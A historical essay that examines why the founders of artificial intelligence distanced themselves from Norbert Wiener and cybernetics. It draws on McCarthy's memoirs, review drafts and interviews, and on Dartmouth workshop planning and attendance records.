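# The founders of artificial intelligence and their distance from Norbert Wiener and cybernetics

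## Wiener, cybernetics and the four founders of artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence got its name in 1955, when John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, put the phrase in the title of a proposal for a summer research project. Histories of the field usually begin with the resulting meeting, the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Researchers were already working on machines that behave intelligently, under the name cybernetics. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had published *Cybernetics* in 1948, and he meant the word to cover the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener did not attend the workshop. More than thirty years later, McCarthy reviewed *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays edited by Brian Bloomfield. He wrote in the review that he had chosen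 the new name partly to escape association with cybernetics, whose emphasis he thought mistaken, and partly to avoid having to deal with Wiener.

Besides its place in the history of the name, the remark matters because Wiener was also warning the public about what intelligent machines might do. Researchers who avoided him may have avoided his warnings too.

### What cybernetics claimed

Wiener (1894–1964) had been famous as a child. His father, a Harvard professor of Slavic languages, schooled him at home and publicised the results. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2005 that Wiener earned a mathematics degree at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at eighteen. The IEEE Computer Society's *Norbert Wiener* dates his arrival at MIT to 1919. He did his best mathematics there in relative obscurity. He liked to think aloud to whomever he met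 on campus. Colleagues respected him, but according to Dyson, those who valued their time learned to hide when they saw him coming. Dyson was reviewing a biography published forty years after Wiener's death, so the story is better evidence of Wiener's reputation than of any particular colleague's behaviour.

Cybernetics came out of Wiener's work during the Second World War, when he and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to design a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to arrive, so the gun has to point at where the aeroplane will be, and the device had to estimate that position from the plane's past track. The US Army chose a simpler system from Bell Laboratories. But Wiener and Bigelow had also tried to describe the pilot and gunner mathematically, which led them to conclude that much voluntary action depends on what engineers call feedback, as Wiener explained in *Cybernetics*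 (1948).

Feedback means using the measured result of an action to correct the next action. A household thermostat, for example, measures the room's temperature, turns the heating up if the room is colder than the setting or down if it is warmer, and then measures again. It doesn't need information about the weather or how well the house holds heat. A badly designed thermostat overcorrects, and the temperature swings between too hot and too cold.

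Suppose a motor multiplies its input by *A*, and feedback subtracts λ times the output from the incoming command *X*. In the steady state, the output is *X* · *A* / (1 + λ*A*). With λ = 1 and *A* = 100, the output is 0.990*X*. If a heavy load cuts *A* to 50, the output falls only to 0.980*X*. Without feedback, it would fall by half.

Wiener and Bigelow took the bolder step of applying this to bodies. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness makes patients overshoot when they reach for something like a pencil, and then swing back and forth out of control. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. The three took this as support for the idea that nerves, muscles and senses form a feedback loop, and published a joint paper in 1943. Wiener later argued that control and communication pose the same problems in living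 tissue as in machines, and he coined the word cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman, to cover both.

Later arguments about cybernetics often depend on the difference between analog and digital. An analog device represents a quantity by something that varies continuously, as the height of the liquid in a thermometer represents temperature. A digital device represents it by discrete symbols, such as the digits on an adding machine. Dyson argues that cybernetics became a theory of analog processes because Wiener's contributions happened to be analog. But in 1940 Wiener sent Vannevar Bush, who headed American wartime research, a memorandum recommending electronic computers that worked in binary digits, and in *Cybernetics* he still preferred digital machines for highly accurate work.

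### The people around Wiener

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, published a model in 1943 in which nerve cells act as switches that either fire or do not, so a network of them can carry out operations of formal logic. Wiener brought Pitts to MIT that autumn. *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, reports that John von Neumann, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, drew on the McCulloch–Pitts model in 1945 when he set out the basic design of the modern computer. On Wiener's recommendation, Bigelow became chief engineer of the machine von Neumann then built. In Britain, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a device that kept readjusting its own connections until it settled into a stable state.

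Much of this circle met at the Macy conferences, ten meetings that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored between 1946 and 1953. McCulloch chaired them. About twenty regular members, including mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists, met with a few invited guests for two or three days at a time. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the meetings, which draws on research by the historian Steve Heims, shows how little doctrine the group shared. At the first meeting a physiologist objected that the brain is more analog than digital, and members were still arguing about this in 1950. Ashby came once, in 1952. Wiener, who had named cybernetics, and von Neumann both stopped attending from 1951 and missed the last three conferences.

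None of the four founders of artificial intelligence appears in the conferences' attendance lists, but Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who created information theory, attended three of the conferences as a guest. He later signed the Dartmouth proposal alongside McCarthy.

### The four founders in 1955

McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon count as the founders because they led the first American centres of AI research. The table shows their situations and Wiener's at the end of August 1955, when McCarthy and his co-signers finished the Dartmouth proposal.

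| | Age | Training | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norbert Wiener | 60 | Doctorate in mathematical logic, Harvard, 1913 | Professor at MIT |
| John McCarthy | 27 | Doctorate in mathematics, Princeton, 1951 | New assistant professor at Dartmouth |
| Marvin Minsky | 28 | Doctorate in mathematics, Princeton, 1954 | Junior Fellow at Harvard |
| Allen Newell | 28 | Degree in physics, Stanford; a year of graduate mathematics at Princeton | Researcher for the RAND Corporation, a research institute serving the US Air Force |
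| Herbert Simon | 39 | Doctorate in political science, Chicago, 1943 | Professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, Pittsburgh |

Wiener was much more famous than the founders, as well as much older. *Cybernetics* is a difficult book, with pages of equations, but it had sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949, as Karl Stephan notes in a review of Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment*. Wiener published a popular account, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in 1950. McCarthy and Minsky had barely begun to publish. Simon already had a reputation for his work on how organisations make decisions, so the wish not to start a career in an older man's shadow is a less plausible motive for him than for a 27-year-old newcomer.

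The four all came to adopt symbolic AI, which treats intelligence as the manipulation of symbols by a computer program. Newell and Simon were the first of them to do so. Around Christmas 1955 they designed, on paper, the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in logic by searching through possible steps and dropping the unpromising ones. They disliked McCarthy's name for the field, "artificial intelligence", and for some years called their work "complex information processing".

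### Contact from 1948 to 1964

By the time he wrote the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy had been dealing with cyberneticians for years, if not with Wiener. In September 1948, while taking graduate courses at the California Institute of Technology, he attended the Hixon Symposium on Cerebral Mechanisms in Behavior, according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *John McCarthy*. Von Neumann and McCulloch both spoke there. From 1952 he and Shannon gathered papers for *Automata Studies*, which came out in 1956 with contributions from von Neumann and Ashby.

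McCarthy reports that Minsky had met Wiener in person, but gives no date. Simon tried for a while to apply cybernetic principles in the social sciences, but in a 1954 letter Wiener bluntly dismissed economic work by Simon and his colleague Charles Holt. David Auerbach mentions the letter in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, his 2017 review of Kline's book for Issues in Science and Technology. Wiener pushed a founder away in that exchange, and he had already cut other ties by refusing military work after the war and breaking with McCulloch's group in 1951.

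All four founders attended the Dartmouth workshop in the summer of 1956. By 1958 McCarthy and Minsky were both at MIT, where they set up the group that became its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Wiener was a professor there until he became emeritus in 1960, and McCarthy left for Stanford in 1962, so the three men were at the same institution for about four years.

Belonging to the same institution is weak evidence of contact, since Wiener travelled a great deal. A new preface to *Cybernetics*, which he signed in Cambridge in March 1961, suggests how much notice he took of his colleagues at MIT. It discusses learning machines at some length. He praised Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM, which could beat its own programmer after ten to twenty hours of learning and play. He also mentioned machines for proving theorems in geometry and work on programming at another MIT laboratory, but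 he did not name McCarthy or Minsky. Perhaps their work did not bear on his point, but the omission makes it harder to attribute the distance entirely to the founders. Wiener died in Stockholm on 18 March 1964, while Minsky was still at MIT.

### Personal avoidance and intellectual difference

Wiener warned about the consequences of cybernetics from the start. In *Cybernetics* he predicted that automatic machines would devalue routine mental work as the steam shovel had devalued digging, until many people had nothing to sell that an employer would buy. He also feared that the machines would be used in war and would concentrate power in the hands of unscrupulous people. Later, most fully in a 1960 article in *Science*, he added that a machine would pursue a badly chosen goal exactly as given, and might act too fast for people to correct it.

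The founders' distance from Wiener has two main explanations. They may have avoided him because of his character or standing, whatever they thought of his ideas, or they may have disagreed with him about how to build or study intelligent machines. McCarthy gave both reasons in consecutive clauses, so his remark doesn't show which mattered more. Both may be true, to different degrees for different founders.

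The best evidence that the founders avoided Wiener for personal reasons would be a letter from 1955 or 1956 in which one of the Dartmouth organisers argued against inviting him because of his behaviour. Without such a letter, we can look at how the founders treated McCulloch and Ashby, cyberneticians who shared much of Wiener's outlook. If the founders welcomed them while avoiding him, disagreement over ideas cannot be the whole reason.

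If the founders were equally cool toward every cybernetician, including those they liked, that would suggest their differences were intellectual. So would technical writing from the time that explained why they preferred programs to feedback devices. Newell and Simon are useful here because they worked in Pittsburgh, well away from Wiener's corridor monologues. If they reached the same position as McCarthy for reasons they recorded at the time, a personal motive was not necessary to reach it. Recollections from the 1980s should count for less on either side, because by then people knew that cybernetics had faded and symbolic AI had flourished, and could easily remember an old dislike as a sound technical judgement.

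If the founders did neglect Wiener's warnings about consequences, disagreement about method would not be enough to explain it. A person can think analog feedback a poor route to intelligence and still worry about a machine with the wrong goal, because that worry does not depend on how the machine works inside. Replies that attacked Wiener personally, or silence from people who had clearly read him, would suggest avoidance, though silence can also come from lack of interest. Replies that took up his argument and rejected it would mean that his concerns did reach the new field and that the founders thought them wrong.

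## McCarthy's accounts of why he chose the name

McCarthy explained the name "artificial intelligence" at least three times between 1987 and 2007, and mentioned Wiener in only one of them. The earliest of these explanations is in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a short memoir he wrote almost thirty-two years after the proposal. He warned at the start that he was relying on memory and had neither interviewed anyone nor looked at documents.

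### *Automata Studies* and the 1987 memoir

McCarthy's story of the name begins in the summer of 1952, when he and Minsky worked in Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories. When McCarthy and Shannon later collected papers on machine intelligence for what became *Automata Studies*, Shannon wanted a modest title, so he ruled out any phrase suggesting that machines could be intelligent.

In mathematics, an automaton is an abstract machine that moves between internal states according to its input. A coin-operated turnstile works like a simple one. It has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push through the gate locks it again. Mathematicians can prove much about what such machines can do without asking how to make one behave intelligently.

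McCarthy thought many of the papers that arrived were pedestrian. When he had to name the summer project, he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast", and after some thought he chose "artificial intelligence". He vaguely remembered seeing or hearing the phrase before, but nobody had found an earlier use.

The memoir doesn't mention Wiener or cybernetics, even where a reader might expect it to. McCarthy wrote that electronics and control systems had inspired many more people to think about intelligent machines around the time of the Second World War. This nearly describes how cybernetics began, but he didn't use the word. He also listed some of the scientists who he knew were interested in intelligent machines when he planned the project. He included von Neumann and Donald MacKay, a British physicist whom he would group with the cyberneticians a year later, but not Wiener. McCarthy had saved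 an earlier version of *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) ten days before, and it has the same account of the name, so he did not cut a mention of Wiener between the two.

McCarthy thought the bold name had helped. In the spring of 1958 he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner, who ran MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory. Wiesner was enthusiastic, and McCarthy credited the Dartmouth project with helping them avoid a blank stare. He added that the organisations that resisted the name longest had contributed little to the subject.

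But the name may also have had a drawback. In *An Interview with John McCarthy*, conducted by William Aspray in March 1989, McCarthy said that IBM had stopped its AI research in 1959, allegedly in part because machines as smart as people were bad for the company's image. His account suggests that Shannon's caution about titles had some basis.

### The quarrel with Schopman

Fifteen months after the memoir, McCarthy was drafting a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book in which philosophers and social scientists examined the field from outside. He described the review as mainly negative. The passage about Wiener is part of his answer to J. Schopman's chapter, "Frames of Artificial Intelligence", in which Schopman tried to explain the birth of AI in 1956 using a method he called the social construction of science and technology.

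Schopman attributed the Dartmouth meeting to people who were dissatisfied with how scientists then studied human behaviour. McCarthy replied that Schopman had either made this up or copied it from journalists who had. He complained that Schopman had neither interviewed the participants, almost all of whom were still alive, nor looked for documents from the time. Schopman also got Wiener's first name wrong, calling him Robert.

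Schopman had also named many earlier works as influences on the pioneers of AI. McCarthy replied that many of them had not influenced him "except negatively", and that someone would have to ask Minsky, Newell and Simon about themselves. He then gave his reasons for avoiding cybernetics. He was discussing whether earlier work had shaped his own, not why Wiener missed the Dartmouth workshop, and he did not mention invitations there.

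McCarthy says that escaping association with "cybernetics" was "one of the reasons" for inventing the term "artificial intelligence". He gives two grounds for wanting to escape it, and only the second concerns Wiener himself. The concentration of cybernetics on analog feedback "seemed misguided" to him, and he wished to avoid having to accept Wiener "as a guru" or else argue with him.

McCarthy's use of the word "guru" suggests that he was thinking more of Wiener's standing than of his character. A young researcher who called his work cybernetics while rejecting the emphasis on feedback would have had to defend that choice against the subject's famous founder, who was more than thirty years his senior. That would have been difficult even if Wiener had been agreeable. Given the stories about Wiener, McCarthy may also have heard that arguing with him was unpleasant, but he doesn't say so.

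The two considerations are also hard to separate. McCarthy expected to argue with Wiener because he disagreed with him. If he had thought feedback was the right route to intelligent machines, he would have had less to argue about and might not have minded having Wiener as a guru.

McCarthy also does not describe meeting Wiener in any of these accounts. He did describe his one private conversation with von Neumann in *Oral History of John McCarthy*, an interview that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson recorded with him in September 2007. McCarthy had an idea for representing a brain and its environment as automata, and von Neumann urged him to write it up. The only interaction with Wiener he mentions is an argument he wanted to avoid, which suggests that he was judging Wiener by reputation.

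### What changed between the drafts

McCarthy saved successive drafts of the review on a Stanford computer, and several dated ones survive. *An other try at reviewing the question of Artificial Intelligence* (1988), saved on 22 April, is a page of general remarks about the sociology of science and why some ideas appear later than they could have. It does not discuss the field's name.

McCarthy's *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield* (draft of 11 July 1988) already contains the passage on Wiener in its final wording. He saved a longer draft two weeks later (*Review*, 25 July 1988) and was still revising the following summer (*Review*, 30 June 1989).

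| | 11 July 1988 | 25 July 1988 | 30 June 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage on cybernetics and Wiener | Present | Same wording | Same wording |
| Statement that "some of us" avoided the name cybernetics | Present | Present | Cut |
| Minsky's view of Wiener's influence | Absent | Added | Kept |
| McCarthy's guess at who Schopman's "Walter Gibbs" was | The physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs | Gibbs or Walter Pitts | Most likely Gibbs, possibly Pitts |

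The row about Gibbs is trivial, but it helps show how McCarthy revised. Schopman had written that a "Walter Gibbs" influenced Wiener, and McCarthy's guess about this person comes immediately after his sentence about Wiener as a guru. McCarthy changed the guess twice but did not change the sentence about Wiener.

He also became more careful elsewhere. In July 1988 he stated flatly that there had been no lectures on human behaviour at Dartmouth, but by June 1989 he had removed the statement. He also dropped a joke that even sociologists can count. The text on his Stanford web pages, dated June 2000, leaves the Wiener passage unchanged. McCarthy's repetition of the passage does not independently confirm it, but does make it unlikely that it was a careless remark he would have withdrawn on a second reading.

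The sentence McCarthy cut matters more. In both July drafts, he wrote that the founders' approaches to intelligence were quite different from those of Wiener, von Neumann and McCulloch, and that some of the founders had carefully avoided the name "cybernetics" to keep this distinction clear. This motive is purely intellectual, and it concerns von Neumann and McCulloch as well as Wiener.

By June 1989 McCarthy had deleted the sentence about avoiding the name, though he kept the one before it. He may have thought the deleted sentence repeated what he said later in the review, or decided that he could not speak for the others. The deletion makes Wiener look more important to the choice of name than he does in the drafts, where McCarthy also explained avoiding the word without referring to Wiener's standing.

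McCarthy checked some of his history with other people. His notes in the file of 11 July include a message asking Newell whether the work at RAND had started as informally as McCarthy's project at MIT. By 25 July he had heard from Minsky, who said that Wiener had not influenced him. Other people could confirm McCarthy's motive only if he had talked about it in 1955.

### The interviews of 1989 and 2007

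McCarthy gave the interview to Aspray between drafts of the review. They discussed Dartmouth, but McCarthy gave no reason for the name and did not mention Wiener. Little can be inferred from these omissions, because Aspray asked mostly about time-sharing (many users sharing one computer) and military funding for AI.

McCarthy's silence in 2007 is more informative, because Nilsson asked him what phrase he had used for his interests before he proposed "artificial intelligence". McCarthy answered that he hadn't had one. He said of the workshop, "I had to call it something". As in 1987, he vaguely felt that he had heard "artificial intelligence" before, but he had never managed to trace it.

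By then McCarthy had softened about *Automata Studies*. He told Nilsson that he had hoped for papers on artificial intelligence, and that one or two contributors wrote them while a number of the others wrote only about automata. But the volume also contained a famous early paper on automata by the logician Stephen Kleene, so he "really didn't have any right to complain".

Nilsson didn't ask McCarthy about cybernetics, and McCarthy, who was eighty, was answering without preparation. Still, this was the second time he had left Wiener out of his explanation of the name. He included Wiener only when replying to someone who had claimed that earlier work influenced the founders.

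### How far to trust McCarthy

The memoir and the review do not contradict each other, since McCarthy called avoiding cybernetics "one of the reasons" for the name. He had at least two existing labels to reject in 1955. His disappointment with *Automata Studies* explains why he wanted the word "intelligence" in the proposal's title, and his remarks about cybernetics explain why he did not use the best-known name for work on thinking machines.

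It is harder to explain why McCarthy left Wiener out of his 1987 memoir. Avoiding Wiener was probably a real but lesser reason for the name, which came to mind when Schopman's chapter raised the question of influence. If it had been his main reason, he would probably have said so in a memoir where he was explaining this choice. He is unlikely to have forgotten it in April 1987 and remembered it by the following July. Tact is a weak explanation, because in the same memoir he called many of the papers in his own collection pedestrian.

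McCarthy's memory was also fallible on matters that can be checked. In the memoir he said he believed that Oliver Selfridge, an early AI researcher, had agreed to put his name to the proposal. The four names on it are McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). When he spoke to Aspray two years after the memoir, McCarthy again suggested Selfridge as a possible organiser, then said that Selfridge hadn't become involved until later. Since he misremembered who signed the proposal, he could also have misremembered why he chose a phrase in it.

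Other stories McCarthy told changed very little as he retold them. In his 1988 notes and in both interviews, he said that he and Minsky met Wiesner in a hallway, asked for a few supplies and two programmers, and came away with six graduate students in mathematics. This consistency shows that he had a settled version of the story, but not that it was accurate. There is no similar series of retellings for the remark about Wiener, only one text that he revised around it.

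Hindsight may have influenced the technical part of his explanation. McCarthy writes in the memoir that he had not thought much about using computers for AI until 1955, when he was converted to the idea during a summer job at IBM. He and his co-signers finished the proposal on 31 August that year. If his objection to analog feedback came from a belief in computer programs, that belief was only months old when he chose the name, and decades of working with programs could have led him to remember it as firmer than it was.

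McCarthy may have had earlier grounds for doubt. He told Nilsson that after his conversation with von Neumann he gave up the idea about brains and automata because he could not represent knowledge in the structure of an automaton. His objection was to automata, which are not analog devices, and he didn't say how soon he reached it. Still, it suggests that he could drop an approach on technical grounds even after von Neumann had encouraged him to pursue it. It doesn't show whether "analog feedback" was a fair description of cybernetics.

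Another reason for caution is that McCarthy was arguing that Schopman had overstated the influence of earlier work, so it suited him to say that cybernetics had only pushed him away. But he could have made that point by saying only that he thought analog feedback misguided. The remark about Wiener adds nothing to the argument, and naming a field partly to avoid a dispute with an older mathematician doesn't flatter McCarthy, so he is unlikely to have invented that motive.

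McCarthy probably did want to keep clear of Wiener in 1955. His 1988 admission is less convincing because refusing a guru makes a young man sound independent, and because McCarthy risked little by admitting it when Wiener had been dead for twenty-four years. His testimony cannot show how strong the wish was, or whether he would have used the word "cybernetics" if somebody else had founded the subject.

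McCarthy himself recommended checking recollections against documents. In the review he praised Herbert Stoyan, a historian of the programming language LISP, for writing to everyone involved in its early development and comparing their accounts with documents from the time. McCarthy thought Stoyan ended up knowing more about LISP's early history than any single participant. He advised Schopman to do the same for Dartmouth, starting with a copy of the proposal and any memorandum in which the Rockefeller Foundation had justified funding it. Yet later in the review McCarthy described the proposal's contents "as I remember having written it", apparently relying on memory rather than the document.

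### Later retellings

Some retellings have kept McCarthy's qualification. In a January 2006 newsletter for the workshop's fiftieth anniversary, the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's repeated that escaping association with cybernetics was one of the reasons for the term, without mentioning Wiener in that sentence.

A fuller version now circulates online, citing Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010). In this version, McCarthy chose the name partly because it was neutral. It let him avoid the narrowness of automata theory and cybernetics' emphasis on analog feedback. It also let him avoid having to accept "the assertive Norbert Wiener" as a guru or argue with him. This version combines the story about *Automata Studies* with the reply to Schopman, as though McCarthy had given all the reasons together.

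The two accounts fit, so it is reasonable to combine them. But "neutrality" poorly describes what McCarthy remembered. Shannon had wanted a neutral title for *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy recalled reacting against it. He said he wanted to nail a flag to a mast, as a ship's crew does when it intends not to surrender.

The word "assertive" is not in McCarthy's passage either, in any of the drafts or in the web text. It may well be true of Wiener, but adding it makes McCarthy seem to have said that Wiener's personality was the problem. McCarthy wrote that he did not want Wiener as a guru or an opponent, and did not explain why.

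## Dartmouth records on who was invited and who was not

*Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, by Grace Solomonoff, draws on the kind of documents that McCarthy had recommended to Schopman. She had copies of the Rockefeller Foundation's file on the workshop and the notes of two participants: her late husband Ray, who worked for a company in New York in 1956, and Trenchard More of MIT's electrical engineering department. These documents show whom the organisers had in mind at several dates and who eventually came. They contain less evidence of motives, because people who draw up lists of names rarely record why they left somebody out.

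### Planning the workshop

McCarthy first approached the Rockefeller Foundation in February 1955, asking it to fund a summer seminar of about ten people. In June he and Shannon met Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, to discuss what kind of proposal it might fund. Grace Solomonoff, citing a letter of 17 June in the foundation's file, says the participants they suggested included Minsky, Rochester, von Neumann, the McGill University psychologist Donald Hebb, Ashby, possibly MacKay, and Selfridge, whom she describes as connected with Wiener's cybernetics group. She says there were others, so Wiener could have been among them, but she would probably have reported it, since she mentions him to explain who Selfridge was.

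On 2 September the organisers sent the foundation *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which asked for a two-month study by ten people. It listed seven aspects of the problem. The third, "neuron nets", comes closest to cybernetics and concerns how to arrange hypothetical nerve cells to form concepts. The organisers credited Pitts, McCulloch, Minsky, Rochester, Holland and several others with work on this. Neither the main text nor the short biographies of the four organisers mentions Wiener or uses the word "cybernetics".

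Wiener was not best known for models of nerve nets, so his absence from that list of researchers needs no special explanation. The absence of the word "cybernetics" is more interesting, because the organisers praised work by members of the Macy conferences, who had adopted that name for their subject, in the document that introduced the name "artificial intelligence". The omission fits McCarthy's later statement that he wanted to escape association with cybernetics, although the main text is only about five pages long and covers little of the history of any idea.

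According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 for two months, but on 30 November Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. He called the grant "a modest gamble" on a field that his colleagues found hard to grasp.

Yet the foundation already knew Wiener's work. It had given him and Rosenblueth a five-year grant in 1946, according to a chronology from MIT's guide to his papers, reproduced in the online archive index SNAC under *Wiener, Norbert, 1894-1964*. The SNAC entry also lists Morison among Wiener's associates. Wiener's name might have reassured a hesitant funder, but there is no sign that the organisers used it. They may have wanted to do without him, or may not have thought of him as someone who worked on their problem.

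By early 1956 the organisers were choosing participants. A letter of 23 February mentions inviting Newell and Simon, whom McCarthy had met in Pittsburgh. In March Minsky wrote to the other three organisers to recommend Ray Solomonoff, calling him a "best buy". Solomonoff constantly filled notebooks with summaries of his own and other people's ideas, and Minsky thought that having him there would make the final report much easier to write.

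Minsky's letter shows the organisers discussing candidates frankly, so if one of them had objected to Wiener, the objection would probably appear in a letter like this. The passages that Grace Solomonoff quotes do not mention Wiener. Minsky did predict that the group would agree so well on "philosophical and language matters" that it would waste little time on them. Someone who hoped for such agreement might have preferred not to invite Wiener, but Minsky did not make that connection.

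On 26 May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven people who planned to attend:

- for the whole period, Minsky, Bigelow, MacKay, Ray Solomonoff, McCarthy himself and John Holland, a young researcher at the University of Michigan;
- for four weeks, Shannon, Rochester and Selfridge;
- for the first two weeks, Newell and Simon.

The list omits Wiener but includes Bigelow, his wartime partner on the gun-aiming project. Bigelow and MacKay made up a third of the group that planned to stay all summer. With so few places, the omission of any one person proves little.

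### Who came

According to Ray Solomonoff's notes, the workshop ran for about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August. Only Solomonoff, Minsky and McCarthy stayed throughout. Many participants came for a day or less, and MacKay and Holland never came. Trenchard More took attendance for two weeks in July, and in the first week he recorded only himself, McCarthy, Solomonoff and Tom Etter.

Ray listed 20 people who came at some point. Four of them had close ties to cybernetics: Bigelow, Selfridge, Ashby and McCulloch. Some later accounts say that Bigelow stayed away, but Ray's notes record him speaking on 15 August. McCulloch heard Ray's first talk on 10 July and was there again two weeks later. Neither McCulloch nor Ashby had been on McCarthy's May list of eleven, so people could take part without being on it.

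Ashby led the discussion on 23 July. He mentioned his new book, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, and described how the homeostat worked. Each of its four units had a magnetic needle that stayed near the centre while the system was stable. If a needle swung far enough to hit a stop, the machine changed some of its input connections and repeated this until all the needles settled.

Ray and More wrote down two problems with the homeostat. It had no memory of earlier solutions, so if it learned to handle one situation and then a second, it took as long as before to handle the first again. The time it needed also grew exponentially with the number of units. If each unit had ten possible settings, four units would have 10,000 combinations and eight would have 100 million.

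McCarthy thought the only real problem was how to speed up such a search. Ray noted that Ashby agreed but had fewer ideas about how to do it. A year after he chose the field's name, McCarthy was discussing cybernetics with one of its leading figures, so he was not avoiding cyberneticians in general.

### McCarthy's mailing list and More's list

McCarthy lost his list of those who attended the workshop. In September 1956, after the workshop, he circulated a different list. *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem* (McCarthy, 1956) named 47 people, himself included, so that they would know who wanted to receive papers on the subject. It included Ashby, Bigelow, MacKay, McCulloch and Selfridge. It gave MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics as the address of six people: McCulloch, Shannon, Peter Elias, Robert Fano, Walter Rosenblith and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. It omitted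 Wiener, although it included Hartley Rogers, a logician in MIT's mathematics department, where Wiener was a professor.

This omission is more telling than Wiener's absence from the May list, because adding a name to a mailing list takes little effort and commits nobody to spending a summer together. McCarthy could easily have got Wiener's address, and several people on the list knew him well. SNAC records that Wiener, Shannon and Fano taught a summer course together in 1953 on the mathematics of communication.

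But McCarthy's list was incomplete, and he promised to send an updated one. It lacks Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was among the best-known work discussed at Dartmouth, as well as Etter and Kenneth Shoulders, who also came. Von Neumann and Pitts are missing too. McCarthy may have left Wiener out on purpose, overlooked him, or assumed he had no interest in receiving papers on "the artificial intelligence problem". Wiener was so famous that an oversight is the hardest of these explanations to believe.

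Wiener appears on one list, More's, where he is 30th of 32 names, just after Pitts. More said he had ordered the names roughly by "attendance, interest, centrality or suggested attendance", as he saw it from his weeks at Dartmouth. The list does not show that Wiener attended, because nobody below 21st place on it is among the 20 people Ray recorded as coming.

Wiener's place on More's list could mean that somebody suggested inviting him. MacKay and Holland, who planned to come but didn't, are close to him on the list, at 25th and 28th. But More mixed four criteria in the list, so he may have included Wiener only because Wiener was important to the subject or might be interested in it.

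The date of More's list is also uncertain. Grace Solomonoff dates his file to the summer of 1956, but cites the same file for a note he wrote in 2002. If More compiled the list decades later, he may have added names he thought belonged there. The list is a reason to keep looking for an invitation, but not evidence that anyone sent one.

### The cyberneticians compared

The table covers people with close ties to cybernetics who appear in at least one of these records. Bigelow, McCulloch, Pitts, von Neumann and Wiener belonged to the core group at the first Macy conference in 1946, according to the American Society for Cybernetics. Shannon is not in the table because he was one of the Dartmouth organisers.

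| | Suggested in June 1955 | On the list of 26 May 1956 | Came | On McCarthy's list of 47 | Place on More's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Bigelow | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| McCulloch | Not named | No | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| Ashby | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 13 |
| MacKay | Possibly | Yes | No | Yes | 25 |
| Pitts | Not named | No | No | No | 29 |
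| Wiener | Not named | No | No | No | 30 |
| Von Neumann | Yes | No | No | No | Absent |

The organisers suggested or planned for five of the seven people besides Wiener, and four came, so they did not shut out cybernetics as a whole. They planned for Bigelow and MacKay to stay all summer and let Ashby lead a discussion of the homeostat, which they would hardly have done if they had wanted to keep the subject out of their new field. According to the history column in Communications of the ACM, AI's leaders drew firm boundaries later, during the 1960s, to keep out some of the topics and approaches they had inherited from cybernetics.

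This makes it harder to explain Wiener's absence by a general dislike of his subject, but his treatment wasn't unique. Pitts has the same entries as Wiener apart from one place on More's list, even though the organisers cited Pitts's work in their proposal. Von Neumann dropped out of the plans after June 1955 and was seriously ill with cancer by then or soon afterwards.

### Whether anyone invited Wiener

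Grace Solomonoff does not report that Wiener was invited, that he refused, or that anyone decided against asking him. She cites Nilsson's 2010 book for McCarthy's wish to avoid Wiener, not a letter from the time. She had the foundation's file and had interviewed McCarthy, so she would probably have used such a letter if she had known of one.

In *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, the historian Ronald Kline (2011) used unpublished archives to study the origins of the workshop. He describes the relationships between cybernetics, automata studies and AI in the 1950s as complex, which fits the mixed attendance at Dartmouth better than a story in which AI simply broke away from cybernetics in 1956.

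Citing Kline's article, Grace Solomonoff writes that Bernard Widrow, an engineer at MIT, visited the workshop, and that Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley, whose work on neuron nets the organisers had cited in their proposal, apparently did too. She also cites Kline for Minsky's move from brain models to symbols after that summer, and for the view that Newell and Simon's symbolic approach made its debut at Dartmouth and replaced the brain modelling associated with cybernetics.

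Minsky's biography in the 1955 proposal lists a machine he had built to simulate learning by nerve nets and a doctoral thesis on the same subject. So when the organisers were choosing participants, at least one of them was still doing research that a cybernetician would have recognised as cybernetics. The later disagreement about symbols cannot explain why Minsky would have wanted to leave Wiener out in the spring of 1956.

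The known records contain no invitation to Wiener, but this is only moderate evidence that nobody sent one. Ray Solomonoff's papers probably wouldn't include such an invitation even if it existed. The *Directory of Box A*, a catalogue of part of them, lists proposals, technical reports and notes on talks, but no letters in which the organisers discussed whom to invite. The foundation's file is a better place to look, but McCarthy had no obligation to tell Morison about people who declined, and he could have asked Wiener by telephone or through Shannon.

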